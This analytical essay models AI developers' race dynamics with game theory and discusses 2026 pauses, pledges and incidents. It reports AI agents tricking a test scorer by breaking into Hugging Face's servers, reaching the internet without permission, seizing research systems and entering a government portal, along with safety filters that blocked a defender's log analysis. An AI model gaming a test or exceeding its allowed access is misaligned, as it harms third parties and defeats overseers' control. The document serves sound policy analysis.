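Suppose each developer promises to hold back for as long as the other does, and to speed up for good after a breach. A developer that breaks the promise gains 10.5 points at once. In every later generation it gets 5 points instead of 42.5, a loss of 37.5. The weights on all later generations add up to w/(1 − w), so keeping the promise pays when

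37.5 × w/(1 − w) ≥ 10.5, which simplifies to w ≥ 10.5/48, or about 0.22.

This condition is fairly easy to meet, since a developer can care less than a quarter as much about the next generation as about this one and still do better by keeping its promise.

The threat need not be permanent either. If both developers race for one generation after a breach and then resume holding back, w has to be at least 0.28 (10.5/37.5), which is only slightly harder to meet. The shorter threat is also more believable, because endless racing would hurt the developer that kept its promise as much as the one that broke it, and would expose both to a 30 percent chance of disaster in every generation.

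However, the condition shows only that restraint can last once both developers expect it. Racing can also last if each expects the other to race. A developer might have to choose between always racing and holding back until a breach. At w = 0.25, it should hold back only if it is at least 60 percent sure that its rival will do the same. At w = 0.5, it needs to be only 10 percent sure. Repeated dealings turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint requires less trust when the future matters more. These results assume that a developer notices a breach within one generation.

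### When one generation could decide the contest

Retaliation deters only if the cheat is still within reach. Suppose that a developer that speeds up alone has a chance k of gaining a lead its rival can never close. With that lead, it gets the 53 points for speeding up alone in every later generation. Without it, retaliation follows and it gets 5. The condition for keeping the promise becomes

w × (1 − k) ≥ 0.22.

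At k = 0.5, restraint requires a w of at least 0.44. Once k passes 0.78, no amount of patience is enough. These thresholds assume a permanent lead is worth 53 points a generation, which is probably too low for a developer with no serious competitor left. If the lead is worth 100 points a generation, restraint becomes impossible once k passes about 0.39.

If the current generation is certain to decide the contest, the developers are back in the original game. A known end date also undermines their promises, even if it is several generations away. Each developer would speed up in the final generation regardless of what happened earlier, so it loses nothing by breaking its promise in the generation before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation back to the present. Not knowing when the contest will end therefore helps developers hold back, up to a point.

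A matching promise works best while no single generation of models matters very much. It becomes unreliable as developers start to think that the next model could build its own successors and put them far ahead of everyone else, which is also when they would most want rivals to slow down.

### The conditions companies have written for themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing and releasing more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

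If every developer adopted that condition, it would bind at most one of them, because only the leader can have a significant lead. It would bind none of them when the top developers are about even, which is when the pressure to race is likely to be greatest.

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The last requirement limits how far standards can fall, since two companies with the same clause can't each justify lower standards by pointing to the other. Both could still lower their standards almost to the level of a careless third company.

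In a later statement, OpenAI promises to respond to an unacceptable safety risk with measures that include slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That passage doesn't mention rivals, but OpenAI alone decides when a risk is unacceptable.

The argument for conditions like these is that a careful company that stops alone may achieve little, because its rivals carry on, its customers leave, and the least careful company sets the pace. In the small model, a developer facing a fast rival gets 2 points for holding back and 5 for going fast too.

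But by the same numbers, holding back alone is a pointless sacrifice only if the developer counts just its own payoff. If it joins the race too, the chance of disaster doubles from 15 to 30 percent. It gains 3 points while its rival loses 48, and people outside both companies bear the added danger without any share in the prize.

The other objection is that two developers that each promise to slow down once the other does can both keep their word without ever slowing down. A critic at the blog Tech Trenches made this complaint about a June 2026 Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, he recalls describing it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

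Much depends on who slows down first. In the repeated game, each developer starts by holding back and speeds up only after it sees a breach. A company that waits for proof of its rivals' restraint does not hold back at the start, and if every company waits, none will slow down. A common start date would solve this, and the agreement could then release a party only if someone broke it. Neither company's policy sets such a date.

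### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development later, particularly if AI systems start designing their successors faster than people can follow. The letter does not ask any company to slow down now, Fortune (2026) reported. "They don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories.

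OpenAI responded with a statement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreeing that AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It is hard to hold a company to a promise about "some point in the future".

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety work.

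Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and finally democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In the second step, rivals would promise one another to limit their pace, but Amodei gave no figure for the limit. He noted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

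The replies were warm but mostly vague. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Elon Musk endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer that only withheld capabilities could keep racing in private. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

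President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Both treated a slowdown as something one country would impose on the other.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large and that he believes developers can build it safely.

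In January, Amodei had supported the idea of a pause that every competitor joined. That is consistent with what he said in November if he meant a pause that competitors ignored. But only the first of his three reasons depends on what competitors do.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Dario Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Amodei's answer would show whether he is waiting for his rivals or doesn't want to stop at all.

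Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to build future ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A universal wait would lower k, because a company with a better model could not immediately use it to extend its lead. That would make other promises easier to keep. Anthropic's 14-day wait alone lowers k only a little, since its rivals need not wait.

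### What happened when two developers paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work between July and September 2026:

- On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training resumed later under tighter controls.
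- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller-scale training continued. It restarted on 28 August, OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra*.
- On 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.
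- In September OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause has ended. It lasted 11 days, and work resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Rivals kept releasing models during OpenAI's pauses. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, the day before that pause ended.

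These companies must have planned their releases well before OpenAI's pauses, because training and testing a model takes months. Opus 5.5 was already out when the Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause, around the 25th. The releases therefore don't show that the companies took advantage of OpenAI's restraint. Better evidence of a response would be that rivals moved the start of a training run, or gave research more chips, after learning of the pause, but companies rarely publish such information.

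Another reason the pauses are a poor test of matching promises is that OpenAI stopped because of its own security failures, without a promise from anyone else to stop too. Anthropic had experienced similar, less severe incidents, so it could have paused in response to the same danger rather than to OpenAI's restraint.

OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading developer can stop important training at short notice without an agreement. Altman and Brockman later said that the pause had a real competitive cost and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit reported. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from being at a disadvantage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Both have an interest in stressing the cost, and the pause lasted only 11 days. Amodei wrote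 in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches.

Anthropic's next delay may prove more informative because the company announced it in advance. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if security and alignment work has not progressed enough. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though smaller-scale research continues. OpenAI responded within hours with its proposal for capability limits but did not announce a matching delay.

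Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Rivals deciding whether to match the delay would want better evidence than the filing.

### Developers outside the agreement

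A promise can fail because of a developer that never signed, even if every signatory keeps it. An extended version of the small model adds a third developer. Each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, and a fast developer is four times as fast as a slow one, which reproduces the original odds. The chances of disaster with no, one or two fast developers stay the same as before.

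If all three hold back, each gets about 26.7 points. If the outsider speeds up while the two signatories hold back, it gets 41.7 and they get −0.8 each. The outsider therefore gains 15 points by speeding up, compared with 10.5 in the two-player game. Racing is more attractive to it here because the signatories' restraint gives it two slow rivals to take the prize from instead of one.

The outsider also makes the agreement harder to sustain. A signatory that abandons it and speeds up gets 1.1 points instead of −0.8, and the chance of disaster doubles to 30 percent. The agreement still reduces the danger, but its members gain almost nothing from it.

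Signatories could write a release clause that lets them speed up if an outsider comes within, say, three months of the lead. That protects them, but it also lets one outsider end everybody's restraint. They could instead try to slow the outsider. Amodei favours restrictions on chip exports to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Insofar as outsiders depend on copying the leaders, they will also slow down somewhat when the leaders do.

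In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the concern that Chinese companies would catch up during a pause was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for that, American export controls to hold those companies back, and fear of the Communist Party's reaction to make them less keen to build frontier language models. Chinese companies have since built many such models, which weakens the last reason. thezvi still thinks the American lead is large enough to make the concern manageable.

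The longer the restraint lasts, the more developers have to sign. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for six weeks without anyone else's consent and still be ahead when it restarts. Amodei would like to gain a year or two, but he claimed a lead of several months for Anthropic, so the company would expect to be overtaken if it held back for that long alone.

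## Promises to help a developer that is attacked

A developer that slows down may fear being attacked as well as losing the race. Stronger models are better at finding weaknesses in other people's systems and at fixing those in their owner's, so a developer that falls behind may be easier to attack. A promise from other developers to help it respond to an attack could reduce that fear.

Attackers can copy a developer's model weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model themselves. They can also read private data and code, or corrupt a training run. Another company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can do any of this even if nobody at that company wanted them to.

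The possible responses, from mildest to strongest, are:

| Response | What the helper does | Must it know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells likely victims that an attack is coming or under way | No |
| Technical indicators | Passes on traces that reveal the same attacker elsewhere, such as addresses it used | No |
| Staff or computing power | Lends engineers, chips or access to a model | No |
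| Cutting off | Closes the attacker's accounts or stops supplying it | Yes |
| Retaliation | Breaks into or damages the attacker's systems | Yes |

Companies could promise one another the first four. They mostly can't retaliate, because computer-crime laws generally forbid a private firm from breaking into someone else's machines, even in response to an attack.

None of these responses recovers stolen weights, so help with a theft is most useful before the thief finishes copying them. A developer whose training run was sabotaged, however, could still use borrowed chips a month later.

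### How fear of attack adds to the temptation

Suppose that in the small model the developer that loses the contest also suffers an attack that costs it h points, unless a disaster has already ruined everyone. If both developers hold back, each has a 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 chance of ending up in that position. A developer that speeds up alone has only a 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 chance. Speeding up therefore saves it 0.305h on average, and the temptation becomes

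10.5 + 0.305h.

At h = 20 the temptation is 16.6 points, so fear of attack has added more than half to it.

Suppose other companies have promised to help, keep that promise three times in four, and prevent all of the harm when they do. The expected value of h then falls from 20 to 5, and the temptation falls to about 12.0. Even perfect protection would only bring the temptation back to 10.5, because the winner still gets 100 and the loser gets nothing.

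The figure of three in four is a guess, and the closest evidence for it is how often allies honour defence promises. Developers would probably be somewhat reluctant to lend engineers to an attacked rival in the middle of a race, because doing so would slow their own work.

Nobody has measured h either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. That pressure could include fear of attack, but it sounds more like fear of losing customers and the lead. One signatory, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Governments probably have more reason than companies to fear what a stronger rival would do to them. If h is close to zero for companies, a response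 promise between them will hardly change their pace, even if they keep it faithfully.

### Protection only for developers that hold back

An agreement can also withdraw protection from a party that speeds up. The table shows the payoffs at h = 20 when the rival holds back.

| Arrangement | Hold back | Speed up | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 33 | 49.6 | 16.6 |
| Protection for everyone | 40.125 | 52.15 | 12.025 |
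| Protection only for a developer that holds back | 40.125 | 49.6 | 9.475 |

Conditional protection does better because a developer that races forfeits it. When everyone is protected, a developer can race and still call for help if it loses. Under conditional protection, a developer gets 49.6 for speeding up and about 40.1 for holding back, so the temptation to speed up falls to about 9.5, slightly below its level when there was no fear of attack.

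The temptation is still well above zero, though, because a developer that speeds up alone will probably win and so doesn't expect to need the protection. Losing it lowers the developer's expected payoff by only 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 points. Perfectly reliable help would lower the temptation to 7.1. Removing the temptation altogether would require an h of about 62 with perfect help, or about 205 (more than twice the prize) with help that comes three times in four.

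Conditional protection changes more for a developer whose rival is already racing. Without protection, the developer gets −11.6 by holding back and −2 by racing. If it is protected as long as it holds back, it gets −1.4 by doing so, which is slightly better than racing. One developer might then race while the other holds back under protection, which would keep the chance of disaster at 15 percent instead of 30. But each would prefer that the other hold back, so both may race anyway. The calculation also assumes that someone other than the racing rival provides the protection.

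These results assume that attackers target whichever developer is behind. A thief who wants the best model will target the leader, which reverses the effects. If the winner is attacked, the temptation is 10.5 − 0.205h, or 6.4 at h = 20, because being ahead is now dangerous. Protecting everyone removes part of that danger and raises the temptation to about 9.5. A promise to help any member whose weights are under attack could therefore encourage racing a little.

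Conditional protection works much better here because the fast developer is now the one most likely to need it. That developer gets 39.4 points for speeding up alone and about 40.1 for holding back. Holding back is also the better reply to a fast rival (about 1.2 points against −2). With these numbers the race ends, but only narrowly, because the first gap is less than a point.

The other members may not carry out a threat to withhold help from a developer that breaks its promise about pace. If criminals were copying the weights of the world's most capable model, rival developers would want to stop them even if the victim had broken its promise, because the thieves could use the model against anyone. Knowing this, a developer may race anyway and count on being helped. Members could make the threat more believable by warning everyone about attacks and withholding only expensive help, such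 as engineers and spare computing power. But a racing developer could probably do without any help that the others can safely withhold.

### Protection and careless security

A promise to help a developer that is attacked could lead that developer to take more risk, because others would bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers similarly worry that people with burglary cover will stop locking their doors.

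If two developers both hold back, the attack again falls on the loser and h = 20, each expects to lose 9.5 points to attacks. Suppose strong security lowers a developer's payoff by 3 points and halves the harm from attacks. Without help, it saves 4.75 points, so it is worthwhile. With help that comes three times in four, the expected loss falls to about 2.4 points, and strong security would save only 1.2. A developer that counts only its own payoff, and so ignores the people a stolen model might harm, then drops strong security and can put the 3 points into scaling instead.

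The usual reply is to cover only developers that meet a minimum standard of security, as an insurer does when it requires a proper lock. A developer that meets the standard spends 3 points on security and expects to lose another 1.2, for a total of 4.2. Without cover, its best option is to buy the same security, for a total of 7.75, so it meets the standard.

Such a standard might slow scaling more than the protection does. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". If every member had to accept the same slowdown before it could count on help, careful developers would fall less far behind careless ones.

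The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could write the standard, though the three companies would have an interest in one that they already meet. About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want an international body to set it. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they proposed in October 2026 that developers should at first keep frontier models physically cut off from outside networks. Depending on how long the isolation lasted, it could delay a model's release and much of the research that relies on the model.

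### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 700 agents involved. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the agents were trying to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on a test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

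No human at OpenAI had ordered this, so a response promise that applied only to deliberate attacks would not have covered it.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom OpenAI told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents messaging one another and reaching the internet without permission | No outside party on record |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue | No outside party on record |
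| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a piece of software in its research systems, shuts that copy down and restarts its cyber tests two days later | The software's maker, about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | – |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe | – |
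| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring connected the signs of an intrusion, using language models to sort real signals from noise. The company expelled the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and informed the police. It had done much of this before it heard from OpenAI.

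Hugging Face wanted a frontier model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company tried Anthropic's Claude models first, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download. The analysis took hours, and the company said it would usually take days.

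This is mixed evidence about how large h is. A company using a freely available model removed agents that ran on a more capable, unreleased one, so being behind did not leave it helpless. But the agents had already taken code and credentials by then.

After the attack, OpenAI joined the forensic investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for vetted defenders. This help was valuable for rebuilding and for defending against future attacks, but it did little to limit this one.

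### What a response promise would have required

Suppose that before May, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had all signed a response promise requiring each to warn the others within a day of finding that its agents had escaped their limits.

OpenAI would have had to warn other developers in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A warning after the 27 June alert would have given them two weeks' notice, and one after the discovery on 5 July would have given them about six days. Any of these warnings might have led Hugging Face to watch more closely. But OpenAI did not yet know whom its agents would attack, and a vague message that some agents had got online might have changed nothing.

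The warning also had to reach someone who understood it. OpenAI admits in its report that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. A duty to warn others achieves little if a company hasn't noticed what its own agents are doing, so that duty would have to come with a duty to monitor them.

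In another case, one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records, but didn't notify the government until 10 September, by email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Under a 24-hour deadline, the government would have been notified at least nine days earlier.

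Under such a promise, Anthropic would have had to help Hugging Face read its logs. The simplest way is for the companies to agree in advance which staff at each may use a model with relaxed filters, so that nobody has to verify a stranger's identity during an attack. Relaxing the filters might have required the government's consent. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that the Trump administration had required American models' cyber abilities to be limited before the models could be released.

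Hugging Face's experience can show whether help arrives, but not whether a frontier developer that counted on such help would slow down. Hugging Face does not train frontier models, so even a perfect response that made it feel safer would not have slowed anyone's scaling.

### When nobody knows who attacked, or the attacker has signed

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack, or whether it was hosted by a company or available for anyone to download. Its allies could still have lent it engineers, but they could not have cut off the attacker because they did not know whose accounts to close.

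Retaliating against the machines that the attack seemed to come from would have harmed bystanders. The agents had worked partly through other people's accounts, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing what they had found. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI system. If Hugging Face had that address by 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted it, a routine exchange of indicators could have identified the attacker three days earlier. OpenAI's agents were still running for most of those three days, and on 19 July they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. A faster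 exchange might therefore have helped OpenAI as much as Hugging Face.

In this case, the signatory best placed to stop the attack would have been the company whose agents were carrying it out. An agreement has to cover that situation. At a minimum, the company responsible should stop the agents, preserve the records and give the relevant ones to the victim, and it should have no vote on how the other signatories respond. OpenAI did much of this without any agreement. It stopped the active tests on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

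A harder question is whether such a company should lose its own protection. Withdrawing it would penalize lax control of agents as well as racing, but would also give the company a reason to hide the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, and might have been slower if disclosure had meant losing its allies. Members could avoid discouraging disclosure by withdrawing protection from a company that conceals an incident or misses the deadline, but not from one that reports an accident promptly.

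The law already gives companies some reason to stay silent. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued in November and that its attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Public authorities, not other developers, have imposed whatever consequences OpenAI has faced. They can act whether or not developers have promised to respond to an attack, and a company's rivals can't waive the penalty in exchange for candour.

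### What today's alert duties would add

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement is the closest thing frontier developers have to a promise to help one another respond to an attack. Members may tell one another about attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, so they could use the agreement to warn of weight theft. But the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a pilot among the Forum's six members, which do not include Hugging Face. OpenAI could have used the agreement to warn Anthropic in June, but not Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents went on to attack.

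The Forum treats responding to an incident as separate from sharing information, and leaves the response mainly to the affected developer's own teams. Its list of outside helpers includes lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but not rival developers. It cautions that requiring companies to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them. It says shared information led to concrete security improvements at member firms in the first year, but doesn't describe any case of one member helping another respond to an incident.

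Neither the White House Accord nor the Paris Declaration obliges signatories to help one another, although OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the declaration. In October, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company contacts affected organisations as soon as it is "confident" that it has found an incident. He gave no deadline, and OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident. He acknowledged that the company should have told Australia much sooner, and said it would support rules on reporting.

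Two larger groups formed after the attack. OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in urging industry and governments to prepare collective action against AI-enabled threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. The call doesn't specify what any company owes a particular victim. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 members pledged to develop and share open security tools. Platformer sees the alliance mostly as lobbying for open models. Even so, the tools might be more useful than a warning to a company in Hugging Face's position, since they would already be on its machines when an attack began.

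Alerts alone would probably do very little to reduce racing. If they avert a tenth of the harm (h), h falls from 20 to 18 and the temptation to speed up falls from 16.6 points to 16.0. Developers also can't sensibly withhold alerts from a member that speeds up, because a company that misses a warning may have a model stolen that then endangers everyone else.

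## Promises not to interfere with one another

A developer may fear interference from the other signatories of an agreement as much as from outsiders. A non-interference promise addresses that fear directly, but it could either reduce or increase racing. A developer that no longer fears sabotage has less reason to hurry, but the promise also removes a threat that gives reckless developers a reason to slow down.

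### Acts the law forbids and acts it allows

Developers can interfere with one another in at least five ways, and the law treats them very differently.

| Act | Example | Usual legal position | What a promise adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Corrupting a rival's training run | A crime | Little |
| Intrusion | Breaking into a rival's servers to read code or copy weights | A crime | Little |
| Copying through outputs | Training a model on the answers of a rival's model | Often a breach of the rival's terms of service | A duty for companies that never accepted those terms |
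| Withdrawing access | Refusing to sell a rival models, cloud computing or chips | Generally lawful if the contract allows it | A duty to keep supplying |
| Lawsuits and lobbying | Suing to delay a rival, or asking a government to restrict it | Generally lawful | A duty to refrain |

A promise not to commit crimes mostly repeats the law. A company willing to risk prosecution for sabotaging a rival would probably risk a breach of contract too. The promise might still help a little. For example, it might let a victim seek compensation from an arbitrator when the courts in the saboteur's country won't act, though the victim would have to prove who did it.

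Promises to refrain from lawful acts add more, because companies are now free to do those things. They are also harder to write, since companies often have good reasons for such acts. A supplier needs to be able to drop a customer that misuses its models. And if a clause ruled out all hostile lawsuits and lobbying, a developer could not tell a regulator that a rival had skipped its safety tests.

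### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI models, including OpenAI's. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI in February, announced that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that the purchase closed in August. It made one of OpenAI's customers part of a rival. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and had already spent months training a model with Cursor.

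OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. On 28 August, after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. That gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for. Until then, Cursor would get no new models, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It also says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

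IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) emphasises competition instead. The market-research firm says the withdrawal makes access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. IDC also notes that the cut-off is only partial, because programmers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. OpenAI may well have had both motives. The change-of-ownership clause let it cancel without proving that Cursor had done anything wrong.

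OpenAI's reasons were unrelated to how fast SpaceX was scaling, so SpaceX could not have kept its access by slowing down. If anything, losing access gives SpaceX more reason to build a strong model of its own, which it was already doing. Other companies that depend on a rival's models may also decide to build their own.

A promise never to cut anyone off would have forced OpenAI to keep supplying a company it didn't trust. A promise that lapsed when the customer broke its terms would have led to a dispute, because the breaches OpenAI cited were by Twitter and xAI, not Cursor. The drafters would have to decide whether the record of a customer's new owner counts, and who judges it. A more modest clause could require longer notice, to give the customer time to find another supplier.

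### Why it matters which developer suffers

Suppose that in the small model interference takes 40 points from its target, and that it has a 0.3 chance of hitting a fast developer and never hits one that holds back. A developer that speeds up then loses 0.3 × 40 = 12 points on average, which is more than the 10.5 points it would otherwise gain by speeding up alone. If its rival holds back, it gets 41 points for speeding up and 42.5 for holding back. If its rival speeds up, it gets −7 for speeding up and 2 for holding back. Holding back is the better choice in both cases, so the race ends even if the developers don't trust each other.

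If the two developers make and keep a promise never to interfere with each other, the temptation returns to 10.5, so they race again and both end up worse off.

Real interference would probably hit restrained developers too. Suppose a restrained developer has a 0.2 chance of being hit, which costs it 8 points on average. The table shows the payoffs when the rival holds back.

| Arrangement | Hold back | Speed up | Temptation |
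|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes, as under a blanket promise | 42.5 | 53 | 10.5 |
| Interference hits fast developers (0.3) and restrained ones (0.2) | 34.5 | 41 | 6.5 |
| Interference hits only fast developers (0.3) | 42.5 | 41 | −1.5 |

Badly aimed interference lowers the temptation only to 6.5, so it does not make restraint worthwhile, and it leaves developers worse off than if they had made the same choices in peace. The temptation depends on the difference between the two chances:

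temptation = 10.5 − 40 × (chance for a fast developer − chance for a restrained one).

To remove the temptation, the difference has to exceed about 0.26. Raising both chances by the same amount achieves nothing except more damage.

By the same formula, a blanket promise reduces the temptation to race if interference is more likely to hit developers that hold back. They may be easier targets because their defences are weaker. If they face a 0.3 chance of interference and fast developers face only 0.2, a blanket promise lowers the temptation from 14.5 to 10.5. It raises the temptation if fast developers are the more likely targets.

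A promise that protects only developers that keep the agreement's safety terms is better whether saboteurs mostly target fast developers or restrained ones. In the first case, it reduces the temptation from 6.5 to −1.5. In the second, it reduces it from 14.5 to 2.5, because restrained developers are now safe while fast ones still face a 0.2 chance of sabotage.

These figures are based on the assumptions that someone is willing to interfere with a developer that breaks the terms and that members can agree on who has broken them. The second assumption is less likely to hold because a company gains when a competitor suffers, so it has a motive to call any successful rival reckless. If each member could decide for itself who had forfeited protection, a conditional promise might protect nobody.

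Copying a model through its outputs has a different effect, because it narrows the leader's advantage without damaging anything. Suppose a slow developer can copy enough from a fast one to raise its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3. The fast developer then gets 0.85 × 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 44.5 points, and the temptation falls from 10.5 to 2. A promise not to copy would raise the temptation back to 10.5, because the fast developer would keep its whole lead. But copying also gives dangerous capabilities to developers that may be less careful with them, which the small model leaves out.

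### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument for keeping the threat of sabotage is about states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. The idea has a predecessor in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

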